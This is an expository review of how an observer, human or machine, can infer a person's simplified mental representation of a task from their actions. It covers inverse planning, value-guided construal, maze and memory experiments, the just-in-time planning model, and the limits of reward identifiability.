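# Inferring a Person's Mental Representation of a Task from Their Actions

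## What a task representation is and how it differs from a goal

A task representation is the set of objects, features, categories and cause-effect relations that a person uses to think about a task. A goal is what the person wants from the task. Both shape the person's actions, so an observer who sees only those actions has to work out which of the two explains them. Psychologists and economists study this problem, as do computer scientists who build systems that learn what people want by watching what they do.

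A commuter buys a coffee every morning before her train. Her favourite café is in a courtyard, and the short way in is through a gate. She does not know that the gate is open, and the long way round would make her miss her train, so she buys a worse coffee near the platform. An observer who knows the gate is open concludes that she prefers the worse café. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which Alice goes to a fast-food counter because she has not noticed the unlocked buildings that lead through to the bakery she likes better.

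The commuter's picture of her walk is a construal, a simplified representation that a person forms of a task, usually by selecting some of its details. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a living room. Someone who wants to pull a coffee table across the room may think about how the table will move and leave out the couch behind her. Her plan works in the room she has in mind, but in the actual room she stumbles over the couch. Leaving things out need not be a flaw, since most of what the commuter ignores (parked bicycles, shop signs) would make no difference to her walk. Ho and colleagues argue that people keep the details that are worth the mental effort, a theory they call value-guided construal.

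### The walk as a mathematical model

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment through its features, which are the properties that can affect a choice. Here, they are where the commuter stands, what time it is, and whether the gate is open. Each of her actions is a step in some direction. The transition function T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. In the real street, pushing the gate takes her into the courtyard. The reward R is a number representing how much she wants an outcome. The courtyard coffee has a higher reward than the platform coffee, and missing the train has a very low one.

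The value of an action combines the reward it brings at once with the rewards she can expect later:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over every state s′ that could come next, V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. People do not always take the best action, so a common assumption is softmax choice, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

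π(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". When β is zero, the commuter chooses actions at random, and when β is large, she takes the best action nearly every time.

Ho and colleagues place the construal in the transition function, T. States, actions and rewards stay the same, but the person plans with a simpler version of T, which Rane and colleagues write as T̃. In the commuter's T̃, pushing the gate leaves her standing in the street. Her goal is in the reward function, R, and her picture of the task is in T̃. The walk an observer sees depends on both.

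### Working backwards from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means estimating a person's reward from her actions, usually on the assumption that she sees the task as it is. Inverse planning is a broader term from psychology: the observer asks which goals, beliefs or construals would make the actions sensible. In its probabilistic form the calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) P(R)

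P(R) is how plausible the observer found each possible reward before watching. P(actions | R) is the probability that someone with that reward would take this walk, which the observer gets by multiplying the softmax probabilities of the person's steps. Those probabilities depend on a transition function, and standard IRL uses the true one. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, state the full assumption that behaviour is optimal for the true dynamics of the task, apart from some noise. This assumption fails for people who are still learning how a task works, a case that Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*.

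For the commuter the assumption does real damage. Someone who liked the courtyard café and planned with the true T would almost certainly go through the gate. She never does, so that reward looks unlikely, and it looks less likely with every morning the observer adds. More data makes the observer surer of the wrong answer. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, because its assumptions exclude the process that produced the data. Rane and colleagues' remedy is to treat the construal as a second unknown:

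P(R, T̃ | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

The observer can now consider a commuter who loves the courtyard café but whose plans leave out the gate. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, had taken the same approach to people steering machines, whose actions may be poor in the real world but nearly optimal under their own idea of how the controls work. But a liking for the platform café and ignorance of the gate may now both explain the same walk.

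People seem to reason backwards from actions without effort. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) had 16 participants watch a dot, described as an alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The video paused along the way so that participants could rate how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall in the middle, and others had a wall with a gap. When the dot went round a wall that had a gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for a goal that was closer through the gap. The observer reasons about the commuter in the same way. This reasoning was sound in the maze because the experimenters had told participants that aliens could pass through gaps, and the model sets the alien's beliefs equal to the actual environment. Baker and colleagues presented this match between beliefs and environment as a special case, and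 sketched a more general scheme in which beliefs depend on what the agent can perceive.

In their second experiment, participants watched the dot move and then judged what its goal had been at an earlier point on the path. A model in which goals can change along the way correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings, compared with 0.57 for a model with one fixed goal. But a simple rule that used only the dot's latest move reached 0.91. The difference between 0.91 and 0.95 was statistically significant, but it is limited evidence that people run a full planning model in their heads.

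### Why an assistant needs the distinction

Suppose a car's assistance system detects that the driver is about to drive over a patch of ice. Banerjee and colleagues note that someone who mostly drives in southern California may have learned to ignore ice, while a driver with long experience in North Dakota will look out for it. A driver who has left the ice out of her plan needs a warning. If the system treats her as someone who accepts the risk to save a minute, it won't warn her and may even suggest icy shortcuts later.

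Rane and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross. An observer who assumes she knows about the lane might infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her. That inference is obviously absurd, but a delivery robot coming down the lane still has to predict whether she will look its way, which depends on whether her mental representation of the street includes the lane. The opposite mistake, attributing every odd choice to ignorance, makes a system annoying. It will keep telling the commuter about the gate even though she goes to the platform café because a friend works there.

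### False beliefs, errors and preferences

A commuter who has never thought about the gate and one who believes it is locked are in different states of mind, but they take the same walk and the same T̃ describes both. Li (2008), in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, points out that a person has to think of an event before she can give it zero probability. Someone unaware of an event is also unaware of its opposite, but nobody can coherently give both zero probability. Schipper (2010), in *Revealed Unawareness*, uses this distinction in a test where the buyer of a firm chooses between three contracts that differ only in a clause about a possible lawsuit. The first makes the buyer liable, the second makes the seller liable, and the third makes the seller liable but requires the buyer to pay extra if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who was certain that there would be no lawsuit would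 reject the third contract, since she would expect to pay the extra. A buyer who is indifferent between all three has not thought of lawsuits.

The test is fragile because, as Li observes, asking someone to rank bets on an event makes her aware of it. Schipper accepts that his method reveals very little if reading the contract has that effect. If the commuter is offered a bet on the gate, she will go and look at it. In a middle case, she knows that the gate opens at seven but doesn't think of it when she picks her route. *Questions in Action* (2022), a philosophical paper, accounts for such cases by making action depend on the questions a person's beliefs address as well as on the information in them.

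Random error should look different from a construal because random errors are inconsistent. A commuter who knew about the gate but sometimes chose badly would use it most mornings and miss it on a few, while one who had left it out of her plan would go past it every day. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) warn against treating such regular departures as noise. If a person smokes every day while wishing to quit, a model could predict her behaviour well and still be wrong about what she values. However, attention itself can vary. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, the driver draws her construal at random, with some construals more probable than others, so she may take account of the ice on one trip and not on the next, which looks much like error to an observer. Habit can also be hard to distinguish from a construal. In *Looking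 deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues report an argument that choices which appear to follow past rewards without planning may come from planning with wrong assumptions about the task.

A task representation is hardest to distinguish from a preference. Ho and colleagues keep the two separate by holding the rewards fixed and simplifying only the transition function. Banerjee and colleagues remove whole objects from the driver's representation, along with their penalties, so a driver who has left a traffic cone out of her plan acts just like one who sees the cone and does not mind hitting it. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, make preferences themselves depend on which properties of the options matter to the person at the time. On that view, if the commuter starts to care about noise once someone mentions it, her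 preference has changed, though one could equally say that her construal has gained a feature. Their later paper, *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), lets the properties that matter vary with the setting, so two choices by the same person may follow different preferences over the same cafés. The gate is an easier case because learning about it would change the commuter's route but not her taste in coffee.

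### How two pictures of one task can differ

The distinction between representing a problem and solving it goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who began to model human problem solving with computer programs in the 1950s. *Human Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1971) distinguishes the task environment, which is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the problem space, which is how a particular person represents the problem in order to work on it. Their example is a knockout tennis tournament with 109 players, in which the organisers want as few matches as possible. Someone who pictures all the possible trees of pairings has too many to search, but someone who counts losers sees that each match removes one player, so every arrangement takes 108 matches. Simon and Newell had only "fragmentary and conjectural" answers about where problem spaces come from, and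 Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, still found the theory seriously incomplete on that point. He also notes that, to identify a person's problem space, they relied heavily on what the person said while thinking aloud, which is not available to an observer who has only the person's actions.

A person's representation of a task can differ from an AI system's in three ways. She may leave out a detail the system includes, use a feature the system lacks, or group things into categories that only partly overlap with the system's.

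The gate is a detail missing from the commuter's construal. The system can already describe this construal, because it is the system's own map with something left out. It can go through the possible omissions and check which of them would make her walk sensible. The number of possible selections doubles with each added detail, so ten details allow 1,024, but the correct selection is among them.

If the system's records hold only prices, distances and coffee ratings, it cannot represent the friend at the platform café. It has to treat the commuter's choice as noise or attribute it to something that happens to go along with it, such as a lower price. Baker and colleagues' third experiment shows the effect on a small scale. Their 23 participants saw dots make detours on the way to a goal, in some conditions through the same unmarked spot each time, and then predicted the route from a new starting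 point. A model that allowed for a hidden stop matched the predictions closely, with a correlation of 0.97 at its best settings. A model with a single goal treated every detour as noise, and its correlation was −0.03. More recently, *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) found that models had to include the relationship between two people to explain what observers infer from the things they do together. The software in *AutoToM* (2025) goes some way towards choosing its own variables by proposing a set of mental states to infer and then adjusting it.

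Two people's categories can cut across each other and mislead an observer even when neither person's list is missing anything. Li's example of an urn with red, black and white balls can show why. One colour-blind man cannot tell red from black, and another cannot tell red from white. Suppose the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, both men have watched many draws, and each is offered a bet that wins ten dollars if the next ball is black and loses ten dollars if it is white. The first man accepts because two balls in three look black to him, while the second refuses because only one in three does. Both want the ten dollars equally, but an observer who assumes that they see three colours would have to explain their choices by a difference in their taste for gambling. Adding or removing a detail would not turn one man's picture into the other's, because they group the same balls differently.

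## Maze experiments on which details people include in a plan

An observer who wants to work out what a person has left out of her plan needs some idea of what people usually leave out. Otherwise, there may be many equally plausible omissions that would explain her path. Value-guided construal offers such an idea, which Ho and colleagues turned into a mathematical theory of which details are worth keeping in mind. They tested the theory with mazes in which they could check whether people had noticed each obstacle.

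### How the theory scores a construal

The theory breaks a task into small cause-effect relations. In a maze, each obstacle contributes one relation: a dot that tries to move into the obstacle stays where it is. A function φᵢ(s′ | s, a) describes relation i by giving a number to every state s′ that might follow action a in state s. A construal c is a subset of these relations, and multiplying their functions together gives the simplified transition function the person plans with:

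T̃(s′ | s, a) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(s′ | s, a), over every i in c

If any relation in the product gives an outcome a number close to zero, that outcome is nearly ruled out. An obstacle outside the subset has no effect on the product, so the dot passes straight through it in the person's plan.

The person now finds the best plan she can in this simplified maze. The plan is called π_c, and she has to carry it out in the real maze, where the obstacles she left out still stand in her way. U(π_c) is the total reward the plan earns there. Every step in these mazes costs one point until the dot reaches the goal, so U is roughly minus the number of steps. The value of representation (VOR) subtracts a mental cost from it:

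VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here |c| is the number of relations in the construal, so keeping an obstacle in mind carries the same penalty as one extra step. Ho and colleagues chose this penalty because it assumes little about how people plan. They note that a hard limit on capacity or the effort of a particular planning method could replace it.

For example, a maze might have two obstacles. Obstacle A lies across the direct route. Someone who represents it plans a detour and reaches the goal in 10 steps, while someone who ignores it bumps into it and needs 16. Obstacle B is in a corner that no sensible route goes near, so representing it doesn't change the number of steps.

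| Obstacles in the construal | Steps in the real maze | VOR | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | −16 | 0.005 |
| A | 10 | −11 | 0.726 |
| B | 16 | −17 | 0.002 |
| A and B | 10 | −12 | 0.267 |

The best construal contains A alone. People may not always find the best one, so the theory lets them choose among construals by a softmax rule:

P(c) ∝ exp(VOR(c) / α)

The temperature α works the opposite way to β in softmax choice, so a small α means that the person nearly always picks the best construal. The last column of the table uses α = 1. The rows that contain A add up to a probability of 0.99 that the person has A in mind, and the rows that contain B add up to 0.27 for B. The experiments test these sums. Ho and colleagues set α to 0.1 for the predictions they registered before collecting data, which would lower B's probability to about 1 in 22,000.

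In this theory, an obstacle can matter a great deal even if it is far from the route the person takes. In the lecture *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, Ho gives the example of a truck blocking a distant bridge. A driver who knows about the truck takes another road and never goes near it, but she could not have planned well without taking it into account.

### What people noticed in the mazes

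In experiments that Ho and colleagues published in 2022, online participants used the arrow keys to move a blue dot across an 11-by-11 grid to a goal. Black walls formed a plus sign in the middle of every grid. The initial set of mazes also had seven blue obstacles, each covering four squares, in an arrangement that changed from maze to maze. Seven obstacles allow 128 possible construals. The researchers had a computer make a plan using each construal and score that plan in the real maze.

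The experiments are about how people select from details that are available to them. In most of them, participants could see the whole maze before they moved, so leaving an obstacle out of a plan meant not using something on the screen. The commuter who has never learned that the gate is open, by contrast, could not have included that fact however carefully she planned.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes. After each maze, they saw the obstacles highlighted one at a time and answered the question "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" on an eight-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. Ratings rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in predicted probability. Ho and colleagues also split the 84 obstacles in two ways, by whether the predicted probability was above 0.5 and by whether the average rating was above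 0.5. The two splits agreed much more often than expected by chance, with an effect size of 0.52, which is conventionally considered large.

People might have given high ratings to obstacles they encountered on the way, whether or not they had planned around them. To address this, a second experiment with 162 people hid the obstacles after the first move, though they still blocked the dot, so participants had to plan the whole route in advance. On half of the trials, the questions came after only two steps, before participants had much of a route to remember. The theory still predicted the ratings, and the effect was only slightly smaller (0.11 per standard deviation).

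A rating of one's own past awareness is an indirect measure, so the third experiment added a memory test. It used four new mazes with obstacles that, like the truck on the bridge, affected the best plan but were far from the best route. After each maze, half of the 156 participants saw a green and a yellow obstacle and had to say which had been in the maze. When the predicted probability was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high. People were also more confident about the obstacles that were relevant according to the theory.

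The last experiments tried to observe planning as it happened. Each obstacle was visible only while the participant's mouse was over it, and participants could not uncover obstacles once the dot started moving. Ho and colleagues ran this version with 167 people on the original mazes and 179 on the new ones. In both groups, the odds that someone would uncover an obstacle roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in its predicted probability, and people spent longer on obstacles with higher predicted probabilities.

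These measures broadly agree. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2025), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, compared the averages for each obstacle across separate groups of participants. Awareness ratings correlated at 0.86 with accuracy in the memory test and at 0.76 with the probability of uncovering an obstacle.

### Seeing, moving and searching

People may remember an obstacle simply because they looked at it or moved past it. Ho and colleagues ran two control experiments to test how much of the result this explains. In one, new participants each saw the same patterns as an original participant, for as long as that person had studied them before moving, but were asked to press a key if a red dot appeared. In the other, participants collected a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's exact route, so they made the same moves without having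 to plan them. Both groups then answered the same questions about obstacles.

The theory still helped to predict the planners' answers after the researchers adjusted for the answers of these control groups, but more for some measures than for others. In the new mazes, its coefficient fell from 0.65 to 0.58 for memory accuracy, from 0.10 to 0.04 for confidence, and from 0.18 to 0.05 for awareness. Seeing the maze and moving through it therefore account for much of the pattern in people's confidence and awareness ratings, which makes the memory test better evidence about planning.

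People might also notice some obstacles more than others because they plan with the complete maze, trying out promising sequences of moves in their heads and noticing the obstacles those moves run into. Computer scientists call this heuristic search. The uneven awareness would then be a by-product of planning, and people would not have formed a simplified picture of the maze. Ho and colleagues tested two kinds of heuristic search along with eight other predictors. Some of the eight came from theories of how people divide a route into stages or carry over knowledge from a simpler maze, but most were distances, such as from the obstacle to the start, the goal or the route taken.

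The researchers put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed them one at a time to see how much worse the model fit. They compared fits using AIC, a score that penalises extra predictors and is higher when the fit is worse. They used a refined version of the theory, in which a person can revise her construal while planning and is penalised only for the obstacles she adds. On every measure, removing value-guided construal raised AIC the most or second most.

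In the first experiment, however, the distance between the obstacle and the person's own route mattered more than value-guided construal. Removing distance raised AIC by 1,080, while removing value-guided construal raised it by 499. The order reversed in the mazes with distant but relevant obstacles. Removing distance raised AIC by 72 for awareness ratings and 6 for memory accuracy, while removing value-guided construal raised it by 484 and 112. Obstacles near a person's route are often the ones she needed to plan around, so relevance and nearness are hard to separate in an ordinary maze. Only the mazes built to separate them showed clearly that relevance has its own effect.

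### Holding on to an old construal

In the theory so far, a person chooses a construal from scratch for each maze. Outside the laboratory, though, people often keep seeing a problem the way they saw it before. The classic demonstration is the candle problem, which Karl Duncker published in 1945. He gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Ho explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that many people miss this because they think of the box only as a container. They know that a box can be tacked to a wall, and they accept the answer as soon as they hear it. Psychologists call this error functional fixedness.

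Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, explain this rigidity by the mental effort of representing details, as in value-guided construal, and of switching from one kind of representation to another. In Ho's everyday example, which is similar to the commuter's courtyard, a pedestrian usually treats a building as one solid obstacle, although she might be able to walk through it. This saves effort nearly all the time, but it makes her slow to notice when going through the building would be quicker.

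To test the explanation, the researchers built mazes from large blocks with notches cut into them. A participant could think of a maze as just blocks, or could include the notches, which made the picture more complicated but sometimes revealed a shortcut. Participants solved 12 training mazes and then 8 test mazes. People whose training mazes gave them no reason to use the notches tended to leave them out, and often kept ignoring them in the test mazes, where a notch would have given them a better route.

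One study had 377 participants and another had 294. Ho reports in his lecture that in the larger study, behaviour in the test mazes depended strongly on the training condition (coefficient −1.90, standard error 0.17). The gap between conditions narrowed somewhat during the test, so people adjusted, but slowly. The researchers compared several computer models of the participants, and the best one included both costs. The cost of complexity also helped predict how long people took to respond.

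An invented example shows how the two penalties combine. Suppose a notch would save four steps, worth one point each, while keeping notches in mind takes away two points and switching to a new kind of construal takes away three. Someone who already thinks about notches gains two points by using this one. Someone who has been thinking in whole blocks would lose a point by switching for this maze alone, so she walks round. Both see the same maze and want the same thing. An observer who did not know what they had practised on could not predict the difference, and might mistake the longer walk for a preference, as with the commuter's gate.

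### Attention spreads to nearby obstacles

Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found that people's awareness of an obstacle is related to their awareness of the obstacles around it, whereas value-guided construal considers only the obstacle's effect on the plan. They reanalysed data from the first two maze experiments, predicting each obstacle's awareness rating from the same person's ratings of the other six, ordered by distance. In the first experiment, the coefficients were positive for the two nearest obstacles (0.26 and 0.29) and negative for the two farthest (−0.13 each). Someone who noticed one obstacle tended to notice those nearest to it and miss those farthest away. The pattern remained after the researchers subtracted the predictions of value-guided construal.

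They also ran a laboratory experiment with 35 people and new mazes. Participants had six seconds to plan while keeping their eyes on the centre of the screen, which an eye tracker checked. The obstacles then vanished and the participants steered from memory. Neighbours had the same effect as before. Because people's eyes mostly stayed still, the effect cannot come simply from looking longer at one part of the maze.

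Value-guided construal described people's ratings better when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right of the maze. Psychologists already knew that people can direct their attention to one half of what they see, and in these mazes participants could do so without missing anything important. Some participants concentrated on one side even when the relevant obstacles were spread over both. How one-sided a person's ratings were in these mazes correlated at 0.88 with how one-sided they were when the relevant obstacles were all on one side. In three mazes, people on average concentrated on the wrong side.

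To account for these findings, the researchers added a "spotlight" to the theory, which blends each obstacle's predicted probability with those of any obstacles within three squares. This raises the predicted probability that an irrelevant obstacle next to a relevant one enters the construal, and lowers it for a relevant obstacle surrounded by irrelevant ones. The spotlight model fit all three sets of data better than the original theory did. In the laboratory data, however, the improvement came entirely from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides, and the original theory did better on mazes with them on only one side.

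Fitting a separate spotlight width for each person improved the predictions much further. The researchers treat this result cautiously because each person had completed few trials and they could not find a suitable width for 7 of the 35. If it holds up, a system that infers what people have in mind will have to learn how widely each person spreads their attention. A person's route would reveal little about this, because including an irrelevant obstacle in their construal doesn't change where they go.

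An *eLife* reviewer suggested a simpler account, in which people mentally trace a path through the maze and their attention spreads along it. In reply, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues pointed to the truck-on-the-bridge obstacles, which people remembered better than irrelevant obstacles close to the path. They accept that people may also trace a path while taking in the maze, which their data cannot rule out.

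### The cost of choosing what to leave out

If value-guided construal describes what goes on in someone's head, the person has to test the plan from each candidate simplification against the full maze to find out whether that simplification is good enough. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, argue that finding the best construal this way takes more work than planning with every obstacle included. If so, the process cannot explain how people cope with limited mental resources.

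Ho and colleagues calculated the ideal construal to see how close people come to it. They never claimed that people go through all 128 construals, and they left open how people arrive at one. This is a fair defence of the experiments, but the theory still lacks an account of the mental process. In his lecture, Ho suggests that people could approximate the best construal by searching, starting from an empty one and adding details. With seven obstacles, only 29 construals contain two or fewer, so the search could be short when few details matter. However, the person would still have to test each candidate against the real maze. Following a finished plan through the maze is easier than finding one there, but it requires checking for obstacles the person was supposed to be ignoring.

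People could also learn from experience which kinds of detail tend to matter, but Chen and colleagues reply that such learning does not transfer easily to a new kind of task. Alternatively, people might look for the best plan they can find in a limited time, but they may then spend effort on construals they later discard.

### Adding details when they are needed

Chen and colleagues propose that people build a construal while they plan, rather than choosing one beforehand. In their just-in-time model, a person starts with only the dot, the goal and the central walls, which are the same in every maze. She imagines a path to the goal and follows it in her head, glancing at the real maze before each imagined step to see whether the next square is free. If an obstacle is in the way, she adds it to her construal and plans a new path from that point. She may forget obstacles that she has not needed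 for a while. The final construal is whatever she still has in mind when the imagined dot reaches the goal.

The path-finding is partly random, so different runs of the model store different obstacles in memory. The share of runs that end with an obstacle in memory is the model's estimate of the probability that a person has it in mind. The model doesn't need to compare whole construals, because it adds each obstacle only when an imagined step runs into it.

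The two theories make different predictions when two routes look promising at the start but an obstacle further along blocks one of them. Value-guided construal predicts that a person will include this obstacle in her plan, since a person who left it out might choose the blocked route. In the just-in-time model, she includes it only if she imagines the blocked route first. If she starts with the open route, she reaches the goal in her imagination without learning about the obstacle.

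Chen and colleagues compared both theories with the data from the 2022 experiments. The just-in-time model was clearly better at predicting which hidden obstacles people uncovered with the mouse. Its predictions correlated with people's behaviour at 0.88 in the original mazes and 0.95 in the new ones, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. In the memory test, the correlations were 0.95 for the just-in-time model and 0.93 for value-guided construal. The test barely distinguishes between the two theories, because their predictions for it also correlated with each other at 0.95.

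The mouse data may favour the just-in-time model partly because of the task's design. Participants never saw the whole maze and had to discover obstacles one by one, much as the model describes. They could not have worked out the ideal construal while obstacles were still hidden. The experiments therefore show how people gather information they lack, but it is less certain that people select from visible information in the same way.

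In a different task, 220 participants saw a picture of a ball hanging above obstacles and predicted where it would land. They then had to say which of two positions an obstacle had been in. Both theories predicted memory well (0.87 for just-in-time and 0.82 for value-guided construal), and again their predictions were very similar. To separate the theories, the researchers designed new scenes for another 50 people, who predicted which of five buckets the ball would fall into. In some scenes, the ball was certain to hit a particular obstacle but would have ended up in the same bucket without it. In others, the ball had only about an even chance of hitting the obstacle, but hitting it would change the bucket.

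An ideal construal leaves out the obstacle that the ball is sure to hit but that makes no difference to the outcome. People remembered this obstacle well, as the just-in-time model predicts, because anyone who imagines the ball falling will come across it. That model's predictions correlated with memory at 0.84, while those of value-guided construal correlated at −0.65, meaning that people tended to remember the obstacles it marked as unimportant. Chen and colleagues had kept the settings from the earlier experiment, so they did not tune the model to this result. But the participants were predicting where a ball would fall, not choosing a route, so the result does not directly show that planners behave the same way.

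Two further experiments, with 100 people each, checked whether participants simply remembered what was easy to see. One used pairs of almost identical scenes with the entrance and exit of a teleporter swapped, which sent the ball along a different path. People remembered the same obstacle better when the ball's path led to it, and their memory for obstacles the ball would miss was no better than chance.

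Chen and colleagues also measured how much work each method takes, using 40 randomly generated mazes. They scored each method on the length of the route, the amount of searching and the number of obstacles held in memory, and varied the weights of the last two. The just-in-time model scored best for most of the weights tested, and on average it held fewer obstacles in memory than value-guided construal did. Value-guided construal scored best only when searching had no weight and memory had little. Including every obstacle scored best when searching had a high weight and memory had a low one.

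The model has been tested only on simple scenes where only the dot or the ball moves and only a few objects matter. In a familiar place, people can also use what they already know. Chen and colleagues give the example of planning a route through one's home town, where useful landmarks come to mind before one starts to imagine the walk. They expect a fuller theory to combine such knowledge with just-in-time additions. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that attention could also limit, early on, which obstacles a person considers.

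If people form ideal construals, an observer can predict what they have in mind from the maze and the goal alone. If people add details as they plan, what they have in mind also depends on which path they happened to imagine first. Two people could then take the same route to the same goal with different obstacles in mind, because one of them had considered and rejected another route.

### How little the route reveals

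Most of the evidence in these studies comes from asking people what they noticed, testing what they remembered or watching what they uncovered with a mouse. An observer who sees only a person's actions has none of this evidence, and the moves were not very informative about which obstacles people represented. In the laboratory experiment of da Silva Castanheira and colleagues, people solved 95 per cent of the mazes in under 20 seconds without straying far from the best path. As the researchers point out, someone who represented every obstacle, relevant or not, could also have navigated successfully. People were even somewhat faster on trials where their ratings departed further from value-guided construal.

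This is partly because, under the VOR formula, the best construal leaves out an obstacle only if including it would save at most one step. A person who simplifies well therefore moves almost exactly like someone who has the whole maze in mind, and an observer cannot tell from the moves which of the two she is.

With the notched blocks, however, the researchers did use people's movements, along with their reaction times, to infer how they represented the maze. They had only a few possible representations to distinguish, and they had designed the test mazes so that ignoring the notches led to a longer route. Using value-guided construal to infer a person's construal from her behaviour, as Banerjee and colleagues do for drivers, also depends on finding situations in which the details she leaves out change what she does.

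## What actions can and cannot reveal in principle

The commuter leaves the gate out of her plan, and this affects where she buys her coffee, so an observer can learn something from her choices about what she knows as well as what she likes. A small constructed example shows what an observer can and cannot infer in this way.

### The café example in numbers

Café A is in the courtyard and café B is near the platform. The café the commuter prefers is worth 10 points to her and the other is worth 6. Each step she walks subtracts one point. A is 3 steps away through the gate and 12 without it, while B is 5 steps away. She follows the softmax rule with β = 1, so each point of advantage a café has over the other multiplies the odds of her choosing it by about 2.7.

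| She prefers | She knows the gate is open | A minus steps | B minus steps | Probability that she goes to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 7 | 1 | 0.25% |
| A | No | −2 | 1 | 95% |
| B | Yes | 3 | 5 | 88% |
| B | No | −6 | 5 | Over 99.9% |

One morning she goes to B. The first observer assumes that she knows about the gate, so he considers only the two rows marked "Yes". He gives them equal priors and puts the probability that she prefers A at 0.3 per cent. A second observer gives all four rows equal priors and arrives at 34 per cent. Ten mornings at B would lower the second observer's figure only to 32 per cent, because a commuter who prefers A and doesn't know about the gate goes to B nearly every time.

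Later she is in another part of town, where both cafés have branches 5 steps away and there is no gate. She picks A. This is strong evidence that she prefers A, because someone who prefers A picks it here 98 per cent of the time and someone who prefers B picks it 2 per cent of the time. The second observer is now 97 per cent sure that she prefers A and 98 per cent sure that she does not know about the gate. The first observer is only 13 per cent sure that she prefers A. If both had watched her go to B twice beforehand, the second observer would still reach 97 per cent, but the first would be at 0.04 per cent.

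These figures depend on the priors, though less than one might expect. An observer who gives ignorance of the gate even a small prior probability does much better than one who gives it none. For example, an observer who initially thinks that only one commuter in ten is unaware of the gate assigns "she prefers A" a probability of 10 per cent after the first choice and 86 per cent after the second.

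A rival explanation is that she knows the gate is open but dislikes using it, and the dislike is equivalent to losing 9 points. Going to A through the gate then loses her 12 points, 3 for the steps and 9 for the dislike, which is the same as going the long way round. Her options are worth −2 and 1, as they would be if she had never heard of the gate, so she chooses B with the same probability. If the dislike is slightly more than 9 points, she also takes the long way on the rare mornings when she goes to A, just as a commuter who didn't know about the gate would. An observer can't tell the two explanations apart, however many such choices she makes. If the observer gives them equal prior probability, he still becomes 97 per cent sure that she prefers A, but continues to think the two reasons for avoiding the gate equally likely.

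Telling her that the gate is open helps separate ignorance from dislike. If she prefers A and did not know the gate was open, she will now go to A more than 99 per cent of the time. If she dislikes the gate, she will still go to A only 5 per cent of the time. If she goes to A after she is told, the odds of ignorance over dislike rise by a factor of 21. If she goes to B, the odds of dislike over ignorance rise by a factor of 385.

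### Why many rewards fit one policy

Under softmax choice with β = 1, the probabilities of two actions reveal the difference between their values:

log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

For a commuter who goes to B 95 per cent of the time, this difference is 3. Her choices on the way to the station show that B is 3 points ahead of A overall, but not why. She may not know about the gate, or she may dislike it. Or she may know about it, not mind it, and like B's coffee 5 points more than A's. Only her choice in the other part of town counts against this last possibility.

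The problem grows quickly with the size of the task. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of a task with 10 states and 3 actions. A policy for this task contains 20 free numbers, but by the paper's count, the rewards, the discount factor and the 300 transition probabilities that the person believes in come to 321 numbers. Most of what a policy leaves undetermined is therefore the person's beliefs about what her actions lead to.

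Knowing those beliefs exactly would still not settle the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since someone who wants nothing cannot choose badly. It also includes less obvious cases. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward as follows:

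R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called potential shaping. It adds a state's number, Φ (discounted), to the person's reward when she enters the state and subtracts it when she leaves. Over a whole walk, these amounts cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, provided that the walk ends somewhere with Φ = 0 or goes on indefinitely. Every route from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the person has no reason to change her route. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are.

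Potential shaping does no harm while the environment stays the same, because the altered reward ranks all policies in the same order, but it becomes a problem when something changes. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward r(s, a) = log π(a | s) always fits a softmax policy perfectly. For the commuter who prefers A and does not know about the gate, this reward is −0.05 for going to B and −3.05 for going to A. These numbers reproduce her behaviour exactly without referring to coffee or walking. But if someone tells her about the gate, a system that uses these numbers will still predict that she chooses B.

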